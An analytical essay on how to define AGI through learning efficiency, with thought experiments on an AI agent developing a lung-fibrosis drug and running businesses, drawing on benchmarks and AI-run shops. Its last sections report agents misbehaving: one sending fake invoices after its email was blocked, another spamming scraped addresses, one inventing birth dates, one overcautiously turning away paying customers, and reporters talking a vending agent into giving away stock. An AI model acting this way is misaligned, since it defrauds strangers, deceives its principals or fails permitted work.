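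In December 2024 Chollet had also offered a practical sign that AGI has arrived, which is that nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) repeats it. A developer cannot meet this condition by training for one test, because the test's designers can make another. But designers might run out of ideas while important gaps remain, especially gaps that only show up over months of work.

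*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) defines AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would have to prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments. Bennett thinks this takes autonomy, motives, an ability to learn cause and effect, and a balance between exploring to gain knowledge and using it. For example, a team looking for a treatment has to decide whether to screen more compounds or go ahead with the best one so far.

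Science is a good choice of occupation for a learning definition because it produces knowledge that nobody had before, so no developer can put all of it into the training data. Bennett's way of comparing systems is less helpful. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes, plus others. This rule doesn't rank a human scientist against a model that was trained on far more chemistry than any person has read but misjudges which experiment is worth running.

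People also use "AI scientist" in a weaker sense. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses the term for a system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments and revises its theories "with a specified degree of autonomy", so a person could still direct the work. According to the paper, human scientists are still better at, among other things, identifying questions that are important and not just tractable. A system with that weakness could be very useful in a laboratory and still fall short of Bennett's standard.

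Bennett also criticises both formulas for treating intelligence as a property of software alone. What a program achieves depends on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings in which someone judges the result. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed widely between two harnesses. For paid work, the remedy is to judge the model and harness together.

### Whether pretraining counts

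Joscha Bach has remarked that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. By that standard, pretraining, the initial training on text, counts against a model. One could answer that pretraining is the model's counterpart of evolution, and that people's evolutionary history is not counted against them when judging how fast they learn.

Chollet's account of evolution makes this answer hard to accept as it stands. He argues that genes can pass on only information that affected survival and stayed true for a very long time. He therefore thinks people are born with a small stock of knowledge, much of it shared with other primates, about objects, other agents' goals, small numbers and basic geometry. That stock doesn't include enzymes or contract law, which a model learns about in pretraining, so in that respect pretraining is closer to an education than to evolution.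 But an employer doesn't discount a chemist's achievements because they depend on her education.

Chollet's formula can treat pretraining as either experience or prior knowledge, depending on what one takes the "system" to be. If the system is the developer's whole training process, pretraining is experience, and every repetition the model needed counts against the system, with no upper limit on the total. If the system is the finished model on its first day at work, pretraining is prior knowledge, so only what the model retained counts, and the prior-knowledge term *P* can never exceed 1. In both cases the formula counts only information relevant to the task, so the model's knowledge of opera has almost no effect on its score when the task is chemistry.

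For autonomous work, it makes more sense to start with the finished model, since that is what a client hires, and ask how much of the job is new to it. In January 2026 Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argued that models reason well only where their training has given them enough knowledge, and that human reasoning has no such limit. Some of their evidence comes from testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles, which are coloured grids given to the model as digits. The instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material, though Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much this helped.

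A developer can also generate training material that covers a field far more densely than existing material does. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles, solves them and checks the answers, and the developer trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a supposedly new puzzle may closely resemble many that the model has practised.

The claim about human reasoning seems too strong. Someone who has never studied chemistry cannot reason well about drug resistance either. Chollet could reply that this person could learn the chemistry from a few textbooks and some laboratory work, without millions of solved problems. That is a good reply, but it implies that people differ from AI systems in how quickly they learn rather than in how they reason.

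Starting with little prior knowledge does not by itself make a system useful for paid work. CompressARC, a tiny network with no pretraining, solves about 20% of the original ARC puzzles by learning each one from its own few examples. It might score well on Chollet's measure for the level of skill it reaches, but it could not do the work of looking for a medical treatment.

### What efficiency is measured in

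Chollet's formula measures learning efficiency in terms of information, though he suggests that computing, time, energy or risk might matter more in particular settings. Bennett includes energy as well as the number of examples. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a new environment but does not count any reasoning, tool use or retries inside the model.

Counting actions allows a comparison between a person and a machine, and it penalises a system that blindly tries everything. But it leaves out the amount of computation used, which can vary greatly. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text), while Deep Think used 138,000. Both saw the same examples, so a measure that counted only examples would rate them as equally efficient.

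Two hypothetical agents have to find a workable dose of a drug. The careful agent runs 10 experiments and spends $2,000 on computing power to choose them. The hasty agent runs 100 and spends $100. If each experiment costs $5,000, the careful agent spends $52,000 in total and the hasty one $500,100. If each experiment is a simulation that costs $5, the careful agent spends $2,050 and the hasty one $600. Which agent is cheaper therefore depends on the price of an experiment, which is a fact about the laboratory rather than the agents.

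*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly treats measures such as action counts as diagnostic aids, not as a definition of good reasoning. Chollet would probably not object strongly, since he presents his formula as a useful guide and says other definitions may be valid too. For a three-year project, money and time are usually what matter, and the number of experiments matters mainly because experiments take both.

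### Which human sets the standard

No one person can acquire every skill that other people can, so "any skill a human can" cannot refer to one individual. People also differ widely in how fast they learn. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one seven-level game, six of ten testers finished every level and one finished none.

No human would meet a standard set by the fastest human learner of each skill. If the standard were an average learner, a system could qualify as AGI and still learn too slowly for research in which only unusually able people make progress. Chollet suggests using the range of tasks that a typical person can learn and comparing how efficiently the system and people reach the skill of a human expert. This doesn't specify which people to compare the system with, but one could name a percentile, as the DeepMind researchers did for performance.

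The natural standard for the treatment search is a trained researcher whom a drug company would hire. This choice also affects the dispute about pretraining, because if she may use what she learned in her degree and her years in other laboratories, it is hard to object to the model's use of what it learned in pretraining.

### A slow learner with a million copies

Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of practice to learn a job and an AI system needs a million. The system falls far short of ARC Prize's standard because it learns a thousand times less efficiently than the person. But its developer has to train it only once and can then copy it. A million people would need a billion hours of practice in total, while a million copies of the system would need only the original million hours, a thousandth as many. The system could therefore take over the whole occupation without being AGI under a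 definition based on efficient learning.

ARC Prize accepts much of this. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that tasks with enough coverage in the training data and a reliable way of checking the results could already be automated "with no new science needed". *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that this kind of automation will eventually transform most of the economy, and names drug discovery as a field where much of it is possible. Chollet made a similar concession in 2019, when he wrote that skill at a task is the right thing to measure if we only want the system to do that task as originally specified.

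The usual reply, that the copies will struggle when the job changes, is weaker if they all need to learn the same thing. If a government rewrites its tax code, the developer can spend another million hours of practice on the new rules and pass the result to every copy, which again works out to one hour per copy. Copying helps much less when each copy needs to learn something different, such as why one particular company keeps losing its best customers, because each copy would then need its own million hours of practice.

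Copies of the system could pool their experience, which would speed up learning wherever clients' problems overlap. But some lessons apply to only one client, and there are few examples to learn them from. If only fifty people in the world have a disease, a system that needs fifty thousand cases to learn how the disease responds to treatment will not get enough cases, however many copies are running.

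## Thought experiment: developing a drug

Suppose a client gives an agent a budget, an email account and one instruction, "produce an approved treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis", and leaves it alone. The disease steadily reduces lung function. About 5 million people worldwide have it, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a news item from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and no existing drug reverses the decline. The word "approved" gives the project a clearer endpoint than "find a treatment" would, because a regulator eventually approves or rejects the drug. The method is still open, and so is part of the goal, since a drug could win approval but do very little for patients.

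The agent can hire laboratories and hospitals and still be autonomous, as long as it decides what they do. Regulators and ethics committees will sometimes make it change its plans, but they do the same to drug companies run by people, so this doesn't count against its autonomy.

Some of the project's time goes to reading, designing and deciding what to try next. A team that could think infinitely fast would eliminate this cognitive delay, but it would still face physical and regulatory delays. Cells take days to grow, a patient's lungs take months to change, and the law requires certain steps and permissions.

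| Stage | What the agent can know beforehand | What it learns only by doing | Wait for feedback | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Published genetics and tissue studies | Whether acting on the target helps patients | Months in cells, years in people | Biology |
| Design a molecule | The target's shape, general chemistry | Whether the molecule binds and is safe | Weeks per round | Thinking, laboratory capacity |
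| Order and interpret experiments | Standard methods, earlier results | Whether a surprise is an error or a discovery | Days to months | Laboratory capacity, thinking |
| Decide whether to stop | Results and costs so far | Whether an abandoned drug would have worked | Often never | Thinking |
| Run trials | Similar trials, the rules | Benefits and side effects in people | One to three years per phase | Biology, law |
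| Deal with regulators | Published rules, past decisions | What they want for this drug | Months to a year | Law |

Bad thinking can also cause physical delay. A team that picks the wrong target in an afternoon may need nine years to find out.

### Choosing a target

A target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose activity a drug changes. An agent could read the published research on IPF and rank the candidate proteins within a day. The ranking would be a set of guesses, because nobody knows whether blocking a protein helps patients until some of them take a drug that blocks it.

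AI has already made one such guess that reached patients. Insilico Medicine (2026), a biotechnology company, announced in September that a first patient had received its IPF drug rentosertib in a phase III trial, the last and largest round of testing before approval. Rentosertib inhibits a protein called TNIK. Generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule, according to *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier trial. Scientists had long studied TNIK, according to *AI Meets IPF*, a post by members of the research team, so the new idea was to treat IPF by blocking it.

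People chose IPF, ran the trials and decided at each point to continue. Rentosertib is therefore evidence that AI can make useful proposals at the first two stages, but we can infer little from it about whether an agent could manage the whole project.

### Designing a molecule

Insilico reports that it takes about 13 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for animal testing, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. AI has saved more time at this stage than at any other so far, and general-purpose models have recently begun to do some of the work.

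OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done with specialised biology software. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the laboratory results. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to bind to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. OpenAI and the protein company Onava tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target.

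The second experiment started from antibodies that already worked. The models rewrote parts of their sequences, and 128 of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies) still bound (70%), as did 179 of 272 fragments of therapeutic antibodies (66%). Modifying a protein while keeping it working is easier than inventing one, so these rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 10.9%.

Anthropic instead let its model Claude use the specialised software throughout. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. Two versions of Claude worked on many targets at once for 48 hours and had success rates of 22.6% and 26.7%. The stronger version, Mythos Preview, reached 35.1% when it worked on each target separately. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10% to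 15%, while 凤凰网 reports 19% for the original tests of RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised model.

The two tests used different targets. OpenAI mainly tested what its model could design without specialised software, while Anthropic tested how well a model could run a whole design campaign. The figures therefore don't show that Claude is three times as good at protein design as GPT-6.2. The treatment project is closer to Anthropic's test, since a sensible agent would use the best tools it could get.

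The success rate also affects the schedule less than one might expect. If every design had the same independent chance of binding, an agent with a 10.9% success rate would need 26 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and an agent with a 35.1% rate would need seven. A laboratory can test either number in one batch, so both agents would wait the same few weeks. In practice, the chances vary widely by target. None of Claude's 90 designs for one bacterial protein convincingly bound it. Only the weaker of the two Claude versions succeeded on TNFα, an inflammation protein that several important drugs block, and Anthropic does not know why.

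Anthropic's staff chose the targets, wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, approved requests such as network access, and ordered the finished designs from Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, two outside companies that made and tested them. According to the technical report (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), the prompt contained the working knowledge of a design campaign but did not specify where on any target to bind or what the protein should look like, and no person contributed to any design decision afterwards.

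In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, the biotechnology writer Horsman (2026) thinks the prompt may be the most interesting part of the release. The prompt covers which tools to use and when, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong. In his view, Claude coordinated software that specialists already use rather than learning the physics of proteins, and this opens the work to non-specialists. He also estimates that the laboratory tests cost over $100,000.

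Both descriptions are accurate. Claude was autonomous once the campaign started, but it began with instructions that took expertise to write. The agent in the thought experiment has only one sentence from its client, so it would have to find or write the other 30,000 tokens itself for every stage of the project. Anthropic's experiment did not test whether Claude could do that.

### Ordering experiments and reading the results

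An agent could save time by replacing laboratory tests with computer predictions, but only if the predictions are reliable. On MotifBench, a computer test of protein design, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7%, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed that advantage in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier protein model, warns that such evaluations are often of limited value because a better score may not make a model more useful in practice.

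AI can already save days in interpreting laboratory results. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw measurements of a compound to process. Claude finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory took four days to deliver its finished report, but most of that time was spent waiting. Its staff spent about two minutes of hands-on time processing each spectrum of the main kind.

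Claude also noticed four unusual peaks in the data and proposed a standard follow-up test with heavy water, which the laboratory had run independently. When Claude received the new measurements, it first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected the number to two. This is a good sign, but the sample was routine and a textbook describes what to do.

A drug project produces harder surprises. For example, a compound that reduces scarring in mice might work just as well in mice bred to lack the protein it targets. The laboratory may have mixed up the mice, or the compound may act on another, unidentified protein. The agent could check the animals' genes within days and search for the other protein over the following months. If it looked only at the reduced scarring, it might begin a human trial without knowing how the drug works, and would have little idea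 which side effects to look for.

Anthropic observes that most recent AI discoveries have come from fields such as mathematics, where checking an answer is relatively fast. Testing an explanation on the mice takes time and money, so the agent has to decide which explanations are worth testing.

### Trials and regulators

Phase I trials mostly test a drug's safety in a small number of people. In phase II, researchers look for signs that the drug works and for a suitable dose, and in phase III they test it in a larger group. Xu Zuojun's team at Peking Union Medical College Hospital led rentosertib's phase IIa trial, an early form of phase II, which enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The patients took a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks.

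The main result was a change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. PUMCH describes the drug's safety and efficacy as favourable, which is generous for a 12-week trial of this size. According to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*, the 95% confidence interval for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6, and the quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive. Xu and colleagues themselves call for longer trials in a larger and more varied group of patients.

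Better reasoning about the same patients would not narrow that interval much. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so halving it would take about 68 people on placebo instead of 17. The hospitals would have to recruit the extra patients and wait while they took the capsules. *Nature Medicine* published the phase 2a results in June 2025. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reported the move to phase III thirteen months later, and the first patient received a dose about two months after that.

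Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that trials will not become a formality even if AI designs drugs that are almost certain to work, partly because trials also produce knowledge about the disease and how the drug affects it. This seems right for a new target, since near-certainty would require evidence about people, most of which does not exist before the trials. It is less convincing for the tenth drug against a well-understood target, because trials of the first nine have already supplied much of the knowledge.

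An agent could draft the regulatory application quickly and answer questions about it the same day. It could also shorten the trials by planning them well, for instance by measuring lung capacity after a year instead of waiting to see which patients survive longer, if the regulator accepts that measure. But it would still need the regulator's permission to proceed. Anthropic, which wants Claude eventually to run drug development from end to end, acknowledges that many aspects of speeding it up depend more on policy and operations than on scientific ability.

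### What faster thinking would save

A new drug commonly takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and about one in ten candidates that enter human trials is approved. The round numbers below fit both estimates. The savings are assumptions about how much time an infinitely fast thinker could cut from each stage while still running every experiment.

| Stage | Years | Years saved by instant thinking | Candidates that pass |
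|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 4 | 2 | (all) |
| Animal and safety tests | 1 | 0.25 | (all) |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Phase III | 3 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Regulator's review | 1 | 0.25 | 90% |
| **Total** | **13** | **3.75** | **about 10%** |

For a drug that succeeds, instant thinking shortens development from 13 years to a little over nine. Even if the agent needed no time for the first two stages, eight years of trials and review would remain.

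Most candidates fail, however, and failures take time too. Every candidate spends five years in preparation and 1.5 in phase I. After that, 60% spend 2.5 years in phase II, 18% spend three years in phase III, and about 11% spend a year in review. The average candidate therefore takes 8.6 years. Since only 9.7% win approval, each approved drug takes about 89 years of project time, including time spent on failures.

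Instant thinking lowers this to 59 years. If the agent instead thinks at human speed but chooses better targets, so that 60% of candidates pass phase II rather than 30%, the total falls to 48 years. With both improvements, it falls to 32. If every candidate succeeded, it would be 13 years even at human speed. Better choices could therefore save more time than faster thinking, although no one knows how much the choices could improve with the evidence available now.

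Drug companies run many projects at once, so nobody waits 89 years. Better choices mainly save them money and spare patients from taking drugs that don't work. An agent that can afford only one project at a time would also save calendar time.

Giving up sooner on weak candidates is harder to get right. Of 100 candidates, 60 reach phase II, where 42 fail and 18 pass. Suppose a stricter agent keeps 21 of the 42 failures out of phase II, but also drops six of the 18 that would have passed. It avoids 67.5 years of phase II trials, yet the project time per approved drug rises from 89 years to 120, because the years already spent preparing the six good candidates are wasted. Stricter screening would look better if we measured money instead of time, since a year of trials costs far more than a year in the laboratory. But the agent would never find out which six good candidates it had dropped, so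 it could not easily learn to do better.

### What people infer about advanced AI

Writers on advanced AI mostly use medicine to argue about how much good such AI would do. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky disputes the claim that superintelligence will cure cancer. She argues that biology's complexity, poor data and badly aligned incentives hold research back more than a lack of intelligence does. In *F cancer*, Marcus agrees that drug development and testing need technical and economic reform, but thinks progress also requires deeper forms of AI that reason better about chemistry, physics and biology.

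The 13-year drug example partly supports both views. Javorsky is right that intelligence cannot remove most of the waiting. But when a drug fails in phase II because its target was wrong, someone misunderstood the biology, and a better reasoner might have seen the problem in existing data. How often better reasoning would have prevented such failures matters a great deal but is hard to establish, because any failure looks more predictable afterwards.

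The same disagreement comes up in a forum discussion of *The costs of caution*, about what would happen if AGI raised the number of biomedical researchers from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. One participant doubts that medicine would jump ahead by a century, because inventing the COVID vaccine took hardly any time while testing, making and distributing it took much longer. A respondent agrees that such bottlenecks would slow progress but maintains that a jump of that size is possible.

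Whether it is possible depends partly on how much of the work can happen in parallel. Given enough laboratories and patients, a huge research force could test a thousand unrelated ideas at once and get all the results in the time one test now takes. It would gain much less if each idea depended on the previous result. With the round numbers above, a cure that needed three rounds of phase II results, each building on the last, would take at least 12 years of phase I and II trials at today's pace, however many researchers worked on it.

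Neither Javorsky nor Marcus proposes drug development as a test of AGI, and a single project would be a poor test. An ordinary team that takes one candidate into trials has about a 10% chance of approval. An agent whose candidates pass phase II twice as often has about a 19% chance, so it would probably fail too. An examiner would learn more from the agent's decisions during the project, such as what it did about the mice.

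## Thought experiment: founding and running a company

The founder of a company never gets an answer as clear as the regulator's decision that ends a drug project, and has to judge from sales, complaints and the bank balance whether the business is working. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Foom and Doom* (2025) that existing AI systems are nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue "with zero human intervention".

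Byrnes adds that if people were like current AI, we could do some narrow parts of founding and running a company ourselves, but other intelligent beings (he suggests angels) would have to keep stepping in to assign us tasks and keep the project on track. People have built companies without such help, but in his view AI systems still need people to provide it.

### A standard that almost nobody meets

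One reader, commenting on the essay online, called this an "insane" standard for AGI because almost every human would fail it, and the few who can build a billion-dollar business take years. The reader suspected that an AI able to do it on demand would already be a weak form of superintelligence. Byrnes replied that he meant the company as an example of something AI cannot do, not as his definition of AGI. He had chosen an extreme example for people who see models pass very hard exams and wonder what could be left to achieve.

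The reader agreed with Byrnes that AGI should be able to figure out things it doesn't know, but objected that people have this ability to very different degrees. Byrnes's reply doesn't answer that objection, because when a system fails to build a billion-dollar company, we can't tell whether it lacks an ability nearly everyone has or only the talent and luck of a few founders.

The analogy with angels is stronger than the company example because it compares AI with humanity as a whole. Most people could not found such a company, but some can, and the rest can work for them, whereas copies of one model don't vary in this way.

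A fairer human-level version would require the agent to achieve what a competent small-business owner does. The agent would get modest capital, a few years and the freedom to hire people. It would have to find something customers want and keep the business going without a person choosing its next step. The business's income would have to cover all its costs, including computing. Many small businesses run by capable people fail, so the test would need several attempts and a comparison with people who started with the same money.

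### What a founder has to do

Suppose an agent has $100,000 and instructions to start a profitable company. It first has to notice an opportunity. It can read about thousands of problems online, but so can its competitors. Some of the most useful facts are unpublished, such as how many hours the owner of a small apartment building spends on energy certificates.

Next the agent has to test whether anyone will pay. Say it advertises a certificate service, and two of the first 100 visitors buy. Assume the business would be viable if 4% of visitors bought, but not if only 1% did. There would be a 23% chance of two or fewer sales if the true rate were 4%, and a 26% chance of two or more if it were 1%. The result fits both rates, so the agent has to decide how much more to spend on finding out.

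If it goes ahead, it has to choose employees after a short interview and divide its money between wages, stock and advertising before it knows which matters most. People will also adapt to its behaviour, a problem that doesn't arise with a drug's effect on the lungs. A supplier who notices that the agent always accepts the first price will charge more. A customer who invents a story that gets a refund can share the story with friends, and it may work every time.

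When sales are slow, the agent has to work out whether the cause is the price, the product or the choice of customers. It also has to realise without prompting that the plan needs changing.

### A year in a simulation

Byrnes imagines how people who expect language models to lead to AGI would get a language model to run a restaurant. They would collect emails and files from successful restaurant owners and train the model on them, or build a "Sim Restaurant" for it to practise in. No human owner learned the business that way. Another participant in the discussion saw no important difference between the human way of learning and this training, since both produce a system that can run a restaurant. The difference matters when the training material is expensive or doesn't exist, which is likely for a business that nobody has tried.

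One existing test is close to a Sim Restaurant. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that studies AI agents by letting them run businesses, has produced much of the evidence in this area. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to an outside description of the test, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. A run takes many millions of tokens, so the agent has to keep working toward its goal for far longer than it takes to answer a question.

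GPT-6 Astra led the table in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. IntuitionLabs gives a human baseline of $844 for the original version of the test, but that figure can't be compared directly with these scores because they come from the second version, which has different conditions. Models have not always run the business sensibly. According to Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed Andon Labs' founders, Claude once tried to call the FBI over a $2 daily charge for the machine.

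Models do less well in a more complicated simulation, in which an agent handles pricing, marketing and budgeting for a fictional company that starts with $1 million. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than that, and a program that followed fixed rules beat every model tested.

### The machines, the shop and the café

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, an experiment that put Claude in charge of a small vending shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could send them requests on Slack. For a fee, Andon Labs' staff restocked the machines and helped with some orders when an agent asked.

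The company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, then signed a three-year lease on a full-size shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. They gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, also lists Google models.

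Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Luna also handles stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and compared Luna to an AI with a checklist. The clerk also called Luna a "decent manager" and said it was flexible about time off.

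KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. The store did not make a profit in that time. By mid-September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the tokens Luna used, according to an SFGate article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

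The Stockholm café also opened in April 2026, with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Without detailed instructions, Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Human baristas prepared the food and drinks and received Mona's instructions through Slack.

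By May 12 the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, some of it on setup. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* puts Gemini's loss at $6,000, which may exclude some setup costs.

The café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days and that its token costs often equalled or exceeded the day's revenue. Cheaper computing alone wouldn't make it profitable, because the revenue from ten purchases would hardly cover a barista's pay for the day.

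### Companies that exist only online

A shop with a long lease is a hard first business for an agent that cannot be there in person. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, tests online businesses, which suit software better. Three models each invented and ran five, with $1,000 for each business.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer something a customer couldn't get from a chatbot.

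| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before computing costs. Astra came first because it did almost nothing and so spent the least, which limited its losses over three days but would never produce a company. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, requested human help 21 times and applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

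Fable's funeral-programme business took in $338 from two orders but lost $503, which implies that it spent about $840. Faisal blames heavy advertising for Fable's losses. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

Eleven sales at a 1.7% conversion rate means roughly 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought about 26 sales and, at the same average price, $1,640 in revenue instead of $698. That would have eliminated most of Fable's total loss of about $1,010, ignoring the costs of computing and of filling the extra orders. Andon Labs concludes that the best models cannot yet run a profitable business but are getting close. This seems plausible for small online businesses, although eleven sales are weak evidence.

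Bottleneck Labs, another group that tests agents, got worse results earlier in the year. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model spent 24 hours running a working iPhone app that already had 61 users, with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It made several sound changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It finished with 66 users, no new revenue and a total loss of $447.

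Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). None earned anything. Together they spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on computing.

### Lost records and unused knowledge

Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Gemini's limited context, which no longer held the old orders.

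This is a failure of memory, but a fairly easy one to fix. Human managers don't remember every order either, so they keep stock lists. A better harness could show the model the current stock before each purchase.

Luna had a similar problem with its own rules. An employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna repeatedly warned the employee and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed and carried out the decision.

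A stock list wouldn't fix every repeated mistake. In photographs of the shop floor, Luna keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking the clerk to remove it. A new human manager might make that mistake once. The mistake is partly a vision problem, but its repetition suggests that Luna lacks continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from experience on the job.

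An AI system can make mistakes that it probably has the knowledge to avoid. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. A modern language model can very likely explain why eggs burst in an oven like that, so Mona probably had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when it suggested the oven.

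Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes because fresh ones spoiled too quickly, but canned tomatoes were no substitute in fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually displayed such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

Real gaps in knowledge are harder to spot. No training data could have included what people walking through Cow Hollow in the summer of 2026 would want to buy. Luna had to find out by trying things, and a failure to do so counts as a failure of strategy rather than knowledge.

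### Customers who bargain and agents that cheat

In late 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to give away all its stock, which bankrupted the business. Andon Labs had handled the machine's hardware and software. A better memory might not have helped, because an agent can remember every sale and still believe a convincing story about why the next item should be free.

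The high scores on Vending-Bench 2 suggest that models have become better at dealing with dishonest suppliers. But simulated suppliers can only use the tricks their designers gave them, while reporters in a newsroom can keep inventing new ones until one works.

Agents can also be the dishonest party. In Bottleneck Labs' seven-model trial, Qwen 3.8 sent so much unsolicited email that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totaling more than $12,000 for work it had not done. A founder who loses one sales channel should look for another, and Qwen did, but its new plan was fraudulent. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the technology forum Hacker News and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs later voided all the invoices and disabled the email accounts.

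Andon Labs found milder cases. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. Neon needed less human help than the other two models, so scoring the models by how often they asked for help would have rewarded some of its dishonesty. An agent that makes up answers to get past obstacles may look more autonomous than an honest one, but its owner would have to supervise it more closely.

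### Poor strategy and too little initiative

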